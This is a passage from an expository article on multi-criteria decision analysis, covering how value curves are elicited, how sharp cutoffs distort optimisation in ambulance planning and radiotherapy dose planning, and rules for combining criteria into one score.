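Correlations between the recovered and the taught functions were nearly all above 0.9, but some of the recovered functions contained large errors. When size and quality were equally weighted complements, importance questions gave an average correlation of 0.93, but the largest error averaged 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the formula added the two criteria. A tiny diamond of perfect quality was worth about 900 dollars under the taught function, but would be worth about 5,000 under an equally weighted sum.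 An optimiser searching for high scores at low cost could easily pick that diamond. For the same function, value-difference questions gave a correlation of 0.99 and a largest error of 0.13.

Value-difference questions were not always more accurate than importance questions. When the price was a plain sum in which one criterion counted four times as much as the other, their largest error averaged 0.36, against 0.11 for importance questions. They correctly identified complements or substitutes for 10 of 12 students, but recognised a plain sum for only 2 of 8. An easy improvement was to combine the importance questions with the price of one middling diamond, which cut the largest error for equally weighted complements from 0.47 to 0.22. There was no clear difference between the two interviewers.

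John and von Winterfeldt then tried four criteria with ten more students and found the weights harder to recover. Two of the students learned a complementary function whose largest weight was four times its smallest. Value-difference questions gave a ratio of 17 for one student and ten for the other, while importance questions gave about three for both. For functions that were not plain sums, no method reliably recovered even the order of the weights. The experiments were small, with one or two students per interviewer for each function, but errors this large suggest that analysts should not rely on a single method.

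The diamond experiments provide less evidence about the curves themselves. Every true value curve in the 1982 study was a straight line, and the interviewers knew this. The students' answers either formed straight lines or wobbled with no consistent bend, so the questions did not seem to introduce curvature. The researchers did not test whether elicitation can recover a true curve that bends, and called for a study that would.

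### Whether there is a curve to find

The students had a definite function to report because a computer had just taught it to them. A tenant has not been taught how much she values rent, and researchers disagree about what her answers describe.

John and Edwards thought their results supported the belief that a client's answers define a "true" preference function. On this view, the client already has a value curve, which the analyst measures with some error. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people partly construct their preferences while they answer. Sun and colleagues follow him and conclude that no objectively true value function exists to compare an elicited curve with. In *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, Carenini and Poole (2002) repeat a comparison from Payne, Bettman and colleagues, who liken elicitation to architecture rather than archaeology because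 it helps build preferences instead of uncovering existing ones.

On a statistics blog, Phil Price describes someone who chooses a phone that is fast, cheap and long-lasting, so they don't need to weigh these qualities against each other. Then they learn that the price has gone up. Price asks whether they have suddenly acquired a preference function, or had one all along and never thought about it. In the comments, one reader suggests that people only ever know snapshots of their weights, which depend on their mood and what they know at the time. Another points out that preferences often don't exist until a person considers the option.

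Anchoring does not settle whether people have a true value curve, because it also shifts people's estimates when there is a correct answer. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 when the sequence started with 1 and 2,250 when it started with 8. The correct answer is 40,320. The shifts in the rent experiment could therefore come from people who have a true curve and report it badly. The diamond experiments do not settle the question either, since a student can accurately report a formula learned an hour ago without having a settled view about rent.

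Each view is probably right about some preferences. The tenant surely preferred lower rents before anyone asked, and if she has struggled to pay €1,300, she may have a good idea of what she would have to give up to pay each extra €100. Carenini and Poole expect people to construct more of their preferences when a decision is unfamiliar and complex, and siting ambulance stations is both for most people.

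If the tenant already has a value curve, an elicited curve is wrong to the extent that it differs from hers. Asking more questions and averaging the answers will reduce random errors, but it won't remove a bias, such as the one caused by always starting with a high value, unless the analyst also varies the starting values.

If a respondent constructs her value curve while answering, there is no existing curve to compare it with. The analyst can still judge it a poor curve if an irrelevant detail would have changed it, or if the respondent rejects its implications after careful thought. Averaging a curve elicited from a low starting value with one elicited from a high starting value is then a reasonable compromise, but it isn't a more accurate estimate, because there was no earlier curve to estimate.

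Whether a curve is wrong also depends on its purpose. Carenini and Poole distinguish between predicting what people will choose and helping them to choose well. For a letting agency that wants to predict which flats people will rent, a curve is wrong if it predicts badly. The agency should therefore question people in conditions as close as possible to those of a real choice, including anything that biases them.

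The ambulance managers want help choosing well, so their analyst should try to remove such influences. Carenini and Poole recommend what Payne, Bettman and colleagues call a "building code" for preferences, which lists common faults in how people construct preferences and a remedy for each. For example, people avoid trade-offs, so the analyst can make them consider the full range of each criterion and show them the weights their answers imply.

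The same reasoning counts against asking too few questions. If an analyst saved the managers time by borrowing most of a curve from similar managers elsewhere, the managers would not have thought the trade-offs through, even if the curve were accurate. Carenini and Poole warn that people in this position may neither understand nor accept advice based on the model.

### How many points, and how to record a range

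Midvalue splitting usually finds three points between the ends of the curve. If the true curve never changes direction, these points limit the error from joining them with straight lines. Between neighbouring points that score 0.5 and 0.75, for example, the true score must lie in that range, so a straight line can't miss it by more than 0.25. Splitting every interval once more takes four more questions and reduces this limit to 0.125.

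The limit applies only if the answers are right. A starting value can move the midpoint by 7% of the range, so it may be better to repeat the first question starting from the other end than to add more points. Respondents' patience and attention matter too, since about a fifth of the people who completed Sun and colleagues' questionnaire gave unusable answers.

The points should cover every level the optimiser can reach. Sun and colleagues started their range at 5 kilometres from work partly because some people dislike living too close to it. If an analyst extended those curves down to zero, an optimiser would give a flat above the office the highest score for distance. The analyst should either ask people about the extra levels or constrain the search to the original range.

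The simplest way to fill in the levels between the points is to join them with straight lines. Ghaderi and Kadziński (2019) do this in *Accounting for Structural Patterns in Construction of Value Functions* because it assumes nothing about the curve's overall shape beyond its direction. They mention several ways to place the points where the lines meet, such as spacing them evenly or putting about the same number of options in each interval. An analyst could instead fit a smooth formula, which needs fewer answers, but the scores then depend heavily on the formula chosen.

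An analyst who has varied the starting value can record a range instead of a single curve. Suppose the tenant settles on a midpoint of €1,170 after a low starting value and €1,230 after a high one. If straight lines connect each midpoint to the ends, a flat at €1,100 scores 0.57 on the first curve and 0.62 on the second. The analyst should keep both scores, because an average would hide the disagreement.

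Ghaderi and Kadziński describe a more general way to find all the curves that fit a person's answers. They treat each answer as a constraint. If the tenant prefers flat $a$ to flat $b$, every acceptable function $V$ must satisfy

$$V(a) - V(b) \ge \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. No curve may fall as its criterion improves, and the overall score must run from 0 for the worst possible flat to 1 for the best. Many different functions usually meet these conditions. To pick one, Ghaderi and Kadziński use linear programming to make $\varepsilon$ as large as possible, which separates the preferred flats from the others most clearly. An analyst who wants a range can use the same constraints to find the lowest and highest score that any acceptable function gives to a particular flat.

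When no positive $\varepsilon$ works, either the tenant's answers contradict one another or her preferences do not have the form the model assumes. Ghaderi and Kadziński suggest asking her to revise some of her answers.

If the same flat comes top under every acceptable function, the tenant can choose it without answering more questions. If the functions put different flats first, the analyst can look for the levels where they disagree and ask her about those.

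## Curve shapes and sharp cutoffs

### Ready-made curves

Eliciting a curve point by point takes time, so engineers often start from a standard shape and ask people for only a few numbers. The best-known shapes are the *desirability curves* that Derringer and Suich published in 1980. *Multiple responses*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the approach as one of the most widely used in industry for products with several measured qualities. The approach assumes that a product is completely unacceptable if any one quality lies outside its limits.

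When more of a quality is better, people name a lower limit $L$, below which the product is unacceptable, and a level $T$ that is good enough. A product at level $y$ then scores

$$d(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y < L \\ \left(\dfrac{y-L}{T-L}\right)^{s} & \text{if } L \le y \le T \\ 1 & \text{if } y > T \end{cases}$$

The exponent $s$ sets the shape of the rise. If the limits are 50 and 90, a product at 70 is halfway between them, so the fraction in brackets is 0.5 and the product's score is $0.5^s$. The table gives the scores for three levels.

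| Level | Exponent 0.1 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.81 | 0.13 | less than 0.001 |
| 70 | 0.93 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 85 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.26 |

With an exponent of 0.1, almost anything over 50 gets nearly the full score, so the curve works much like an all-or-nothing cutoff at 50. With an exponent of 10, most of the reward comes in the last few units before 90. An analyst who sets the exponent by habit is deciding, perhaps without noticing, whether 55 is almost as good as 90 or almost worthless. Asking people one midvalue question would be enough to set the exponent. If they say that 80 is worth half of the full improvement from 50 to 90, for example, the exponent should be about 2.4.

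Some qualities have an ideal level in the middle. People then name a lower limit $L$, a target $T$ and an upper limit $U$, and the score falls away on both sides of the target:

$$d(y) = \begin{cases} \left(\dfrac{y-L}{T-L}\right)^{s} & \text{if } L \le y \le T \\ \left(\dfrac{U-y}{U-T}\right)^{t} & \text{if } T \le y \le U \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Multi-Objective Optimization and Hyperparameter Tuning with Desirability Functions* (Bartz-Beielstein, 2025) uses a textbook example of a chemical reaction whose thermal activity should stay between 55 and 60 units, with a target of 57.5. If both exponents are 1, activities of 56 and 59 each score 0.4, while 54.9 and 60.1 score 0. Different exponents for the two sides penalise missing the target in one direction more than in the other.

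### Why some software smooths the corners

Many optimisers follow a *gradient*. They calculate how the score would change if each variable were adjusted slightly, then move in the direction that raises it fastest. Derringer and Suich's curves are flat outside their limits, so the gradient there is zero and gives the search no direction. At a limit, the curve can have a corner where the slope changes abruptly, and the optimiser may move too far or not far enough.

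The statistics program JMP uses smooth curves for this reason, according to JMP's *Construction of Desirability Functions* (2026). Users set three points, and the program draws a curve through them with exponential tails. The scores at the outer points can be close to 0 and 1 but can't reach them.

Bartz-Beielstein keeps the original curves in his Python software but offers alternatives, including an S-shaped logistic curve. He also describes a setting that replaces every score of 0 with a small positive number. The method combines scores with a geometric mean, so a single 0 makes the total 0. With many criteria, it can be hard to find a candidate that is acceptable on all of them, and a search could start among thousands of candidates that all score 0.

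These changes make the search easier but also alter the judgment the function encodes. An unacceptable product that scores 0.01 instead of 0 is no longer ruled out.

### Why people state cutoffs

People often state a cutoff because someone else has set one. If a regulator judges an ambulance service by the share of calls it reaches within a time limit, its managers have good reason to plan around that limit, even if they think the exact number is arbitrary.

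Cutoffs are also easy to audit. Anyone with the call log can count the responses that took longer than eight minutes, and two auditors will get the same answer without agreeing on the value of each minute. Pass-or-fail items in rubrics for language models have the same advantage. In radiotherapy, doctors usually give planners a list of dose limits, which the planners can check one by one.

An all-or-nothing cutoff describes some situations well because the value really does jump. Someone catching a nine o'clock train gains little by reaching the platform at 8.40 instead of 8.55, but loses a lot by arriving at 9.01. If the next train leaves at ten, arriving at 9.30 is hardly worse than arriving at 9.01.

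An analyst can check whether a cutoff is right by asking about each side of it separately. Would the ambulance managers give up anything to cut a response from eight minutes to five? Would they prefer a nine-minute response to a 25-minute one? If either answer is yes, an all-or-nothing cutoff misstates their judgment.

Sharp deadlines for individual patients can produce a gradual curve for the service as a whole. Suppose each patient survives if the ambulance arrives by some exact minute, and these deadlines are spread evenly between four and 20 minutes. As response time increases, the share of patients who survive falls evenly, from everyone at four minutes to nobody at 20. The planners don't know in advance who will call, so they should use the sloping curve.

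### What a search does with a cutoff

Suppose the ambulance managers are comparing two plans. Plan P reaches 90% of calls in 8 minutes and the other 10% in 25 minutes. Plan Q reaches every call in 8.5 minutes.

With an all-or-nothing cutoff at eight minutes, P scores 0.90 and Q scores 0. Now suppose the managers replace the cutoff with a curve that falls evenly from 1 at four minutes to 0 at 20. An eight-minute response scores 0.75, an 8.5-minute response about 0.719, and a 25-minute response 0. The averages are

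$$P: \; 0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.675 \qquad Q: \; 1 \times 0.719 = 0.719$$

Q now wins. Under the cutoff, it earned no credit because it was 30 seconds late on every call, and a response 30 seconds late scored the same as one 17 minutes late.

An optimiser that designs the plans can also raise the score by worsening service for the people who are already worst served. Once a village is too far away to reach in eight minutes, making its residents wait even longer doesn't lower the score. The optimiser can move the nearest ambulance from the village to a suburb where the response time is 8.5 minutes, and gain a full point for each call it brings under eight minutes.

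The cutoff also gives no credit for improvement beyond it. An ambulance that arrives in four minutes scores the same as one that arrives in eight. The same happens once a desirability curve reaches 1. NIST gives an example from Derringer and Suich in which engineers choose the ingredients of a tyre tread. In the best recipe, one measure of stiffness, which the engineers wanted to maximise, had a predicted value of about 1,571 and had already earned the full score of 1.0, while resistance to abrasion scored only 0.34. Extra stiffness would have added nothing to the score, so the search favoured recipes that gave up some of it for better abrasion resistance. That trade is sensible if the engineers had all the stiffness they wanted, but a mistake if they had only named a level that seemed high enough.

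Improvement past the cutoff adds nothing to the score and usually uses resources that could raise it elsewhere, so the best solutions tend to sit exactly at the cutoff. If one suburb can be reached in six minutes, an optimiser will often let that time rise to the eight-minute limit to bring another suburb within it. A human planner might have left some slack without thinking about it, but the optimiser uses it up wherever that raises the score. Small errors in its predictions can then push many calls over the limit.

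The sloping curve also has limits, at four and 20 minutes. If the slowest tenth of calls in plan P took an hour, the plan's score would still be 0.675. Managers who consider very late responses unacceptable would need to extend the curve or add a constraint.

### Survival instead of coverage

The cutoff can still lead to the better plan. Whether P or Q is better depends on how quickly patients' chance of survival falls. Suppose half of all patients would survive if help arrived instantly, and the chance of survival halves with every five minutes of delay. Out of 1,000 patients, about 150 would survive under P and 154 under Q. If the chance halves every three minutes instead, about 71 would survive under P and 70 under Q. When the chance falls that quickly, the 30 seconds that P saves for most patients outweigh the long wait for the rest.

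Erkut and colleagues used a curve of this kind in ambulance planning. They took existing models that maximise coverage and replaced the time limit with a survival function, which gives a patient's probability of survival for each response time. The encoded function is then the expected number of people who survive a cardiac arrest. They tested the models on data from the ambulance service in Edmonton, Canada, and found that the survival models produced better plans. In their view, coverage models "do not adequately differentiate between consequences of different response times".

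If the researchers measure success by expected survivors, a search that maximises expected survivors should win almost by definition. The Edmonton data add evidence that the two approaches choose different stations in a real city, where they might have chosen much the same ones.

The result also depends on the accuracy of the survival function, which describes cardiac arrests. A few extra minutes would do much less harm to a person with a broken wrist. A service that planned only for cardiac arrests would leave out most of its other patients' needs, which is another case of the omission problem.

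### Radiation doses that stop at a threshold

Radiotherapy planners use one-sided penalties, which are less crude than all-or-nothing cutoffs but still go flat on one side. Their software divides the patient's body into small cubes called *voxels* and searches for machine settings that give the tumour enough radiation while sparing the organs around it. The unit of dose is the gray (Gy). For an organ with a threshold of $\hat d$, a typical penalty is

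$$\sum_i r_i \, \max(d_i - \hat d,\, 0)^2$$

where $d_i$ is the dose to voxel $i$ and $r_i$ is that voxel's share of the organ. The optimiser makes the penalty as small as possible. A large overdose costs much more than a small one, so the formula does distinguish a near miss from a disaster. But a voxel at or below the threshold contributes nothing, whether it gets 24 Gy or none at all.

Fredriksson (2012), in *Automated Improvement of Radiation Therapy Treatment Plans by Optimization Under Reference Dose Constraints*, showed how much improvement such penalties can leave unused. He worked with a phantom, a standard stand-in for a patient, that had a C-shaped target region and one organ at risk. He first made an ordinary plan, the *reference plan*, with these limits:

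| Region | Limit | How the plan enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | At least 95% gets 50 Gy or more | Constraint |
| Target | At most 10% gets more than 55 Gy | Constraint |
| Target | Every voxel gets between 50 and 55 Gy | Penalties with a weight of 100 |
| Organ at risk | At most 5% gets more than 25 Gy | Constraint |
| Organ at risk | No voxel gets more than 25 Gy | Penalty with a weight of 10 |
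| Everything outside the target, including the organ | No voxel gets more than 15 Gy | Penalty with a weight of 1 |

Once a voxel of the organ was at or below 25 Gy, reducing its dose further lowered the total penalty only slightly, because only the penalty with a weight of 1 still applied. At or below 15 Gy, no penalty applied, so further reductions had no effect on the total.

Fredriksson then ran a second search that minimised the average dose to healthy tissue without letting anything become worse than in the reference plan. In one version, no voxel of the organ could receive a higher dose than before, and no voxel of the target could move further from its prescribed dose. A looser version applied the limits to each region's *dose-volume histogram*, a curve showing what share of the region receives at least a given dose. This allowed one part of the organ to receive more if another part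 received less.

| Measure | Reference plan | Limits on each voxel | Limits on the histograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average dose to the organ | 15.1 Gy | 13.7 Gy | 10.7 Gy |
| Average dose to the whole phantom | 5.9 Gy | 5.7 Gy | 5.4 Gy |
| Average dose to the target | 52.7 Gy | 52.8 Gy | 52.7 Gy |
| Dose that 98% of the target reached | 49.5 Gy | 49.5 Gy | 49.5 Gy |

The looser version cut the organ's average dose by 29% with almost no change to the target. The penalties in the first search gave little incentive for this improvement. A voxel whose dose fell from 14 Gy to 5 Gy would have contributed zero at both doses, and one whose dose fell from 24 Gy to 14 Gy would have changed only the penalty with the smallest weight.

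This result comes from one phantom and no patients, so it doesn't show how much typical clinical plans could improve. Fredriksson calls testing on real cases a delicate matter, because any improvement would suggest that patients were getting worse treatment than they could have had.

The obvious alternative is to set the organ's threshold to zero, so that the function penalises any dose. According to Fredriksson, this tends to make it harder to give the tumour enough radiation, and adding a penalty on the average organ dose often has the same effect. A single search with the right weights would probably have produced a plan like his, but nobody knows those weights in advance, and his second search avoids having to find them.

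### Optimising what doctors check

Fredriksson kept the usual penalties for the first search and improved the plan afterwards. Another approach is to optimise the same measures that doctors use to judge the plan. Doctors state many of their goals as points on the dose-volume histogram. For example, they might want no more than 30% of the rectum wall to get more than 22.5 Gy. Planners check this by finding the minimum dose to the hottest 30% of the wall.

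A radiotherapy goal may allow 30% of a volume to exceed a dose limit. A conventional penalty for such a goal ignores the 30% with the highest dose and squares the overdose in the rest. Engberg, Eriksson and colleagues (2017) point out in *Explicit optimization of plan quality measures in intensity-modulated radiation therapy treatment planning* that a plan can miss its goal by a wide margin and still get a small penalty.

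Suppose the goal is that at most 20% of an organ gets more than 40 Gy. In one plan, 21% of the organ gets 60 Gy and the rest stays under 40 Gy. The dose that doctors check is 60 Gy, which is 20 Gy over the limit, but only the 1% of the organ beyond the allowed 20% counts towards the penalty, so the penalty is $0.01 \times 20^2 = 4$. In another plan, the whole organ gets 43 Gy, which is only 3 Gy over the limit, but 80% of the organ counts, so the penalty is $0.8 \times 3^2 = 7.2$. An optimiser minimising the penalty would choose the first plan, even though the dose that doctors check is further over the limit.

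The doctors' own measures are difficult to optimise because they count the voxels whose dose falls on one side of a cutoff. A tiny change in dose either moves a voxel across the cutoff or leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is useless. Zhang, Bokrantz and Olsson (2020), in *Direct optimization of dose–volume histogram metrics in radiation therapy treatment planning*, solved this by treating each voxel's dose as slightly uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.05 Gy. A voxel exactly at the cutoff then counts as half a voxel, and one 0.05 Gy below it counts as about 0.16. The count now changes smoothly with dose, so the optimiser can follow its gradient.

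Zhang and colleagues compared this direct method with conventional penalties. For a prostate patient with 12 clinical goals, the conventional plan missed eight and the direct plan missed none. The difference is smaller than these counts suggest. Six of the misses were between 0.03 and 0.46 Gy, which they consider negligible in practice. The other two were for how evenly and how tightly the dose covered the target, which the conventional penalties did not include.

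For a patient with head and neck cancer, the conventional plan missed five of 16 goals, each by 0.17 Gy or less, and the direct plan again met all 16. The table shows a few of the results.

| Measure | Goal | Conventional plan | Direct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose that 98% of the high-dose target reached | At least 66.50 Gy | 66.33 Gy | 67.31 Gy |
| Average dose to the left parotid gland | At most 26.00 Gy | 25.77 Gy | 25.97 Gy |
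| Average dose to the right parotid gland | At most 26.00 Gy | 25.93 Gy | 26.00 Gy |
| Average dose to the left submandibular gland | At most 40.00 Gy | 39.93 Gy | 40.00 Gy |

All three salivary glands got very slightly more radiation in the direct plan. Its loss function did not reward doses below a goal, so the search stopped at the goal or very close to it. Zhang and colleagues note that many doses ended within 0.01 Gy of their limits, and take this as a sign that their smooth approximation is accurate. It probably is, but one would also expect this pattern from a cutoff. For some other organs, including the brain, the dose ended far below its limit, presumably because sparing them did not make the plan worse in other ways.

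In a third test, they turned most of the goals into constraints and tried to reduce the average dose to each of three swallowing muscles to at most 50 Gy. The direct method prioritised lowering the dose to a muscle only while that dose was above the goal. Two muscles stayed above 50 Gy in both plans, but the direct method brought them down to 55.3 and 53.8 Gy, compared with 60.9 and 57.5 Gy for the conventional method. The third muscle was under 50 Gy in both plans, and its dose was slightly higher with the direct method, at 44.9 Gy compared with 44.4 Gy.

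Zhang and colleagues judged the plans by the same quality score that the direct method optimises, which favours that method. Like Fredriksson and Engberg, they had ties to RaySearch Laboratories, which makes radiotherapy planning software.

### Whether the mismatch disappears

Direct optimisation largely removes the mismatch between the optimiser's function and the doctors' written goals, but it can't correct any mismatch between those goals and how the doctors judge a whole plan.

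The conventional head and neck plan shows how wide the second gap can be. It missed its goals by at most 0.17 Gy, so a doctor who read only the list might well have approved it. But doses in the high-dose target ran from 62.7 to 80.3 Gy, even excluding the hottest and coldest 0.5%. Zhang and colleagues write that such values would probably have been unacceptable in a clinic. The goals for this region were at least 66.5 Gy to 98% of it, more than 74 Gy to at most 5% of it, and an average of at least 69.5 Gy. They set no limit on how hot the hottest 5% or how cold the coldest 2% could get.

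The direct plan had a much narrower range, from 66.2 to 74.6 Gy, but the researchers had also replaced the usual measure for the targets with *mean-tail-dose*, the average dose in the hottest or coldest part of a region. This average changes if some voxels in that part get much hotter or colder, whereas the usual measure gives only the dose at which that part begins.

The prostate case shows the effect of each change separately, because Zhang and colleagues ran the direct method with and without mean-tail-dose. With the same 0.5% left out at each end, the lowest dose in the target was 52.8 Gy in the conventional plan, 55.7 Gy in the direct plan with the usual measures, and 56.9 Gy in the one with mean-tail-dose. Both direct plans met all 12 goals and got a perfect score, although the plan without mean-tail-dose left part of the target colder. So optimising the doctors' measures helped in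 this case, but much of the remaining mismatch now came from the measures themselves.

Mean-tail-dose is also limited because, like every measure based on the histogram, it depends on how much of an organ gets a given dose but not on which part gets it. Two plans with identical histograms can have hot spots in different places, and a doctor may care where they are.

There is some evidence that mean-tail-dose guides a search better than conventional penalties do. Engberg and colleagues generated 89 plans with mean-tail-dose and 289 with conventional penalties for a prostate patient and a lung patient. On the three measures they wanted to reduce for each patient, the mean-tail-dose plans came closer to the best values. Nearly all the conventional plans also broke a constraint. In the median conventional plan, the lowest dose in the target was 2.0 Gy below the required minimum for the prostate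 patient and 3.6 Gy below it for the lung patient. Engberg and colleagues did not examine whether doctors would have accepted the plans.

The advantage was less clear once the plans had to respect the limits of a real treatment machine. In *Increased accuracy of planning tools for optimization of dynamic multileaf collimator delivery*, a study of three patients, Engberg, Eriksson and Forsgren (2018) found that neither method was clearly better on the chosen measures. Mean-tail-dose did better only after they excluded plans that violated a target constraint by more than 1%. They did not manually adjust the conventional plans over several rounds, as planners normally would, so the comparison may understate what conventional penalties can achieve.

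### A slope on both sides of the line

The most direct remedy for a flat stretch in the curve is to give it a slope, so that any improvement raises the score and a worse failure always lowers it further. Zhang and colleagues suggest this for their own method. Their loss function gave no credit for improvement past the threshold, and its corner there made some goals switch between met and unmet during the search. A smooth curve that always rewards improvement should help with both problems.

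A curve can combine a slope with a drop at the cutoff, if people believe there is one. Suppose the ambulance managers score a four-minute response at 1, and the score falls evenly to 0.8 at eight minutes. Just past eight minutes it drops by some amount, then falls evenly to 0 at 28 minutes. If the drop is 0.05, plans P and Q tie at about 0.73. P scores higher than Q if the drop is larger, and lower if it is smaller.

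Before the line, each minute of delay also lowers the value by 0.05. The analyst can therefore ask the managers whether just missing the eight-minute line is worse than a delay from six minutes to seven, which is much easier to answer than whether eight minutes is "the right target". If they say it's much worse, P is the better choice.

Slopes require extra elicitation, since someone has to supply a number for each one. A slope also makes the criterion compete with all the others over a wider range, which is the problem with penalties on average organ dose. And if the curve replaces a strict limit, the search can violate that limit in exchange for gains elsewhere. Fredriksson had to smooth his constraints to make the search work, and as a result one voxel could exceed its earlier dose if others fell well below theirs. He accepts this for radiotherapy because an excess in one voxel requires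 much larger reductions in others, and small violations may be tolerable. When a limit is a legal requirement, it is safer to keep it as a constraint and put the slope on the permitted side.

### A safety margin

If solutions tend to land right at the cutoff, planners can give the optimiser a stricter one. An ambulance service that must arrive within eight minutes might plan for seven.

Predictions are uncertain, so some margin is usually necessary. Suppose the optimiser places a station so that the predicted response time to a suburb is 7.9 minutes, and actual times vary evenly within a minute either side. The optimiser counts every call from the suburb as a success, but ambulances will reach only 55% of them within eight minutes. Ingolfsson, Budge and Erkut (2006), in *Optimal Ambulance Location with Random Delays and Travel Times*, found that models that leave out the delay before an ambulance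 sets off can severely overestimate coverage. Erkut, Ingolfsson and colleagues (2009) compared five coverage models on Edmonton data. The basic model, which ignored uncertainty about both response times and ambulance availability, produced far worse plans than the more sophisticated ones.

These researchers include the uncertainty in the model, which is better than using a fixed margin if the data are good enough. A call with a 55% chance of an on-time response then counts as 0.55, so the score changes gradually near the cutoff instead of jumping.

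A fixed margin is simpler, but it rules out options that might have been fine. Engberg and colleagues added such a margin when they applied the doctors' limits to mean-tail-dose without changing the numbers. The average dose in the hottest part of an organ is at least as high as the lowest dose in that part, so the same limit became stricter and allowed fewer plans.

A margin also leaves the cutoff as sharp as before. With the cutoff at seven minutes, plans P and Q both score 0, so the optimiser ranks them equally.

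### Moving the cutoff to see what changes

An analyst who isn't sure about a cutoff can try several. The table does this for the two ambulance plans.

| Cutoff | Plan P | Plan Q |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 8 minutes | 0.90 | 0 |
| 9 minutes | 0.90 | 1 |
| 12 minutes | 0.90 | 1 |
| 25 minutes | 1 | 1 |

P wins only if the cutoff lies between eight minutes and just under 8.5. The managers shouldn't choose P on the basis of this score unless they have a strong reason to put the cutoff in that half-minute.

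The analyst can test the sloping curve in the same way, by changing the point at which it reaches 0. Q wins whenever that point is later than 13 minutes, so the managers can choose Q without knowing whether a response becomes worthless at 18 minutes or at 25. If they think it might be worthless by 12, Q may not be the better choice.

With two plans, this takes a few minutes. With an optimiser, the analyst has to repeat the whole search for each cutoff, because each cutoff may lead to a new plan. Rescoring the old winner would show only how that plan's score changes. Repeated searches can be slow. With mean-tail-dose, Engberg and colleagues needed about five minutes for each prostate plan, ten for each lung plan and an hour for each head and neck plan.

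If the best plan hardly changes as the cutoff moves, the managers can stop arguing about the exact number. If it changes a lot, they can't learn from the test which cutoff is right, but they can judge the competing plans directly.

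## Combining several criteria into one score

The ambulance managers now have a value curve for response time, and they can get curves for cost and quality of care in the same way. Each plan then has three scores, but the optimiser needs one overall score to compare plans. The analyst must choose a rule for combining the three scores, and that rule determines how much a good score on one criterion can make up for a poor score on another.

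### Four rules and the judgments they assume

In the formulas below, $v_i$ is an option's score on criterion $i$, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion. The weights add up to 1.

In this notation, the *weighted sum* is

$$U = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_n v_n$$

A weighted sum suits people who would let a good score on one criterion make up for a bad score on another, however bad that score is. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold* (Langhans and Lienert, 2016) gives an example from river restoration. If a river's fish are in the worst possible state and the animals on its bed are in the best, a sum with equal weights rates the river's biodiversity as medium.

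The *weighted geometric mean* multiplies the scores instead:

$$U = v_1^{w_1} \times v_2^{w_2} \times \dots \times v_n^{w_n}$$

With a geometric mean, equal percentage changes in a score have the same proportional effect on the combined score, so raising a score from 0.1 to 0.2 helps as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1. The lower a score is, the more the others must rise to make up for a further drop, and if any score is 0, the combined score is 0. Derringer and Suich's desirability method uses the geometric mean with equal weights. In NIST's tyre-tread example, the best recipe scored 0.34, 1.0, 0.49 and 0.76 on its four qualities, which gives a geometric mean of 0.596. A plain average would be about 0.65.

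The *minimum* uses only the worst score:

$$U = \min(v_1, v_2, \dots, v_n)$$

It assumes that an option is only as good as its weakest point. Ecologists also call it "one out, all out".

Under *strict priority*, people rank the criteria, and a lower criterion counts only when options tie on every higher one. Dictionaries order words in the same way, so the rule is also known as lexicographic order. Option $a$ beats option $b$ if, for some criterion $k$,

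$$v_i(a) = v_i(b) \text{ for all } i < k \quad \text{and} \quad v_k(a) > v_k(b)$$

Ranking criteria in strict priority order assumes that no gain on a lower criterion can justify even the smallest loss on a higher one. When the criteria vary continuously, no formula can express this order as a single number, so an optimiser has to work in stages. It first maximises the top criterion, then improves the next without reducing the first. Similarly, Fredriksson's second search for radiotherapy plans reduced the dose to healthy tissue while protecting what the first search had achieved.

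There are also rules between the weighted sum and the geometric mean. For two criteria, the *multiplicative* rule adds an extra term that rewards doing well on both:

$$U = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + k\, w_1 w_2 v_1 v_2$$

The weights no longer have to add up to 1. If both weights are 0.25 and $k$ is 8, a river in the best state on both criteria still scores 1. A river in the worst state for fish and the best for riverbed animals scores 0.25, and one halfway between worst and best on both scores 0.375. An equally weighted sum would give each of the last two rivers 0.5.

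Langhans and Lienert asked five river ecologists and a hydraulic engineer which rule they would use at each point where criteria were combined. The experts chose the multiplicative rule in 37 cases and the weighted sum in 12. They never chose the minimum, which was also offered. The engineer chose the sum every time, while the ecologists used the multiplicative rule for 25 of the 26 combinations of biological criteria. There were only six experts, and they based their choices on explanations and diagrams of the rules. The researchers didn't test whether the chosen rules would rank real rivers as the experts would.

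### When people's preferences don't add up

Sun and colleagues give two conditions for using a weighted sum. One is *mutual preferential independence*, which means that people's preferences over any group of criteria do not depend on the levels of the other criteria.

Suppose the tenant from the rent example is comparing a flat that costs €1,000 and is 8 kilometres from work with one that costs €900 and is 13 kilometres away. If both have parking, she would drive to work, so she prefers the cheaper flat. If neither has parking, she would have to cycle, so she prefers the nearer one. In a weighted sum, parking adds the same amount to both flats' scores and cannot change their ranking, so no set of curves and weights can represent her preferences.

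The geometric mean doesn't solve this problem, because parking would multiply both flats' scores by the same number. A better solution is to change the criteria by replacing distance with travel time, which already includes the effect of parking. The tenant may then be willing to pay the same amount for each minute saved whether she drives or cycles.

The other condition, difference independence, can fail even when people's preferences always point in the same direction. The ambulance managers always prefer a faster response and a crew with a defibrillator. But arriving two minutes sooner at a cardiac arrest helps much more if the crew has one. Those two minutes might save six patients in 100 with a defibrillator and one in 100 without, but a sum of separate scores has to rise by the same amount in both cases. An optimiser could then spend money on getting crews without defibrillators to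 patients quickly.

### What a weight means

In a weighted sum, a criterion's weight is the value of moving from its worst level to its best. *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation* (Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg, 2012) describes a weight as a scaling factor that relates scores on one criterion to scores on the others. A weight therefore has no meaning until someone has fixed the criterion's range, although people often talk about weights as if they measured importance in general, for example when they say that rent matters more than distance.

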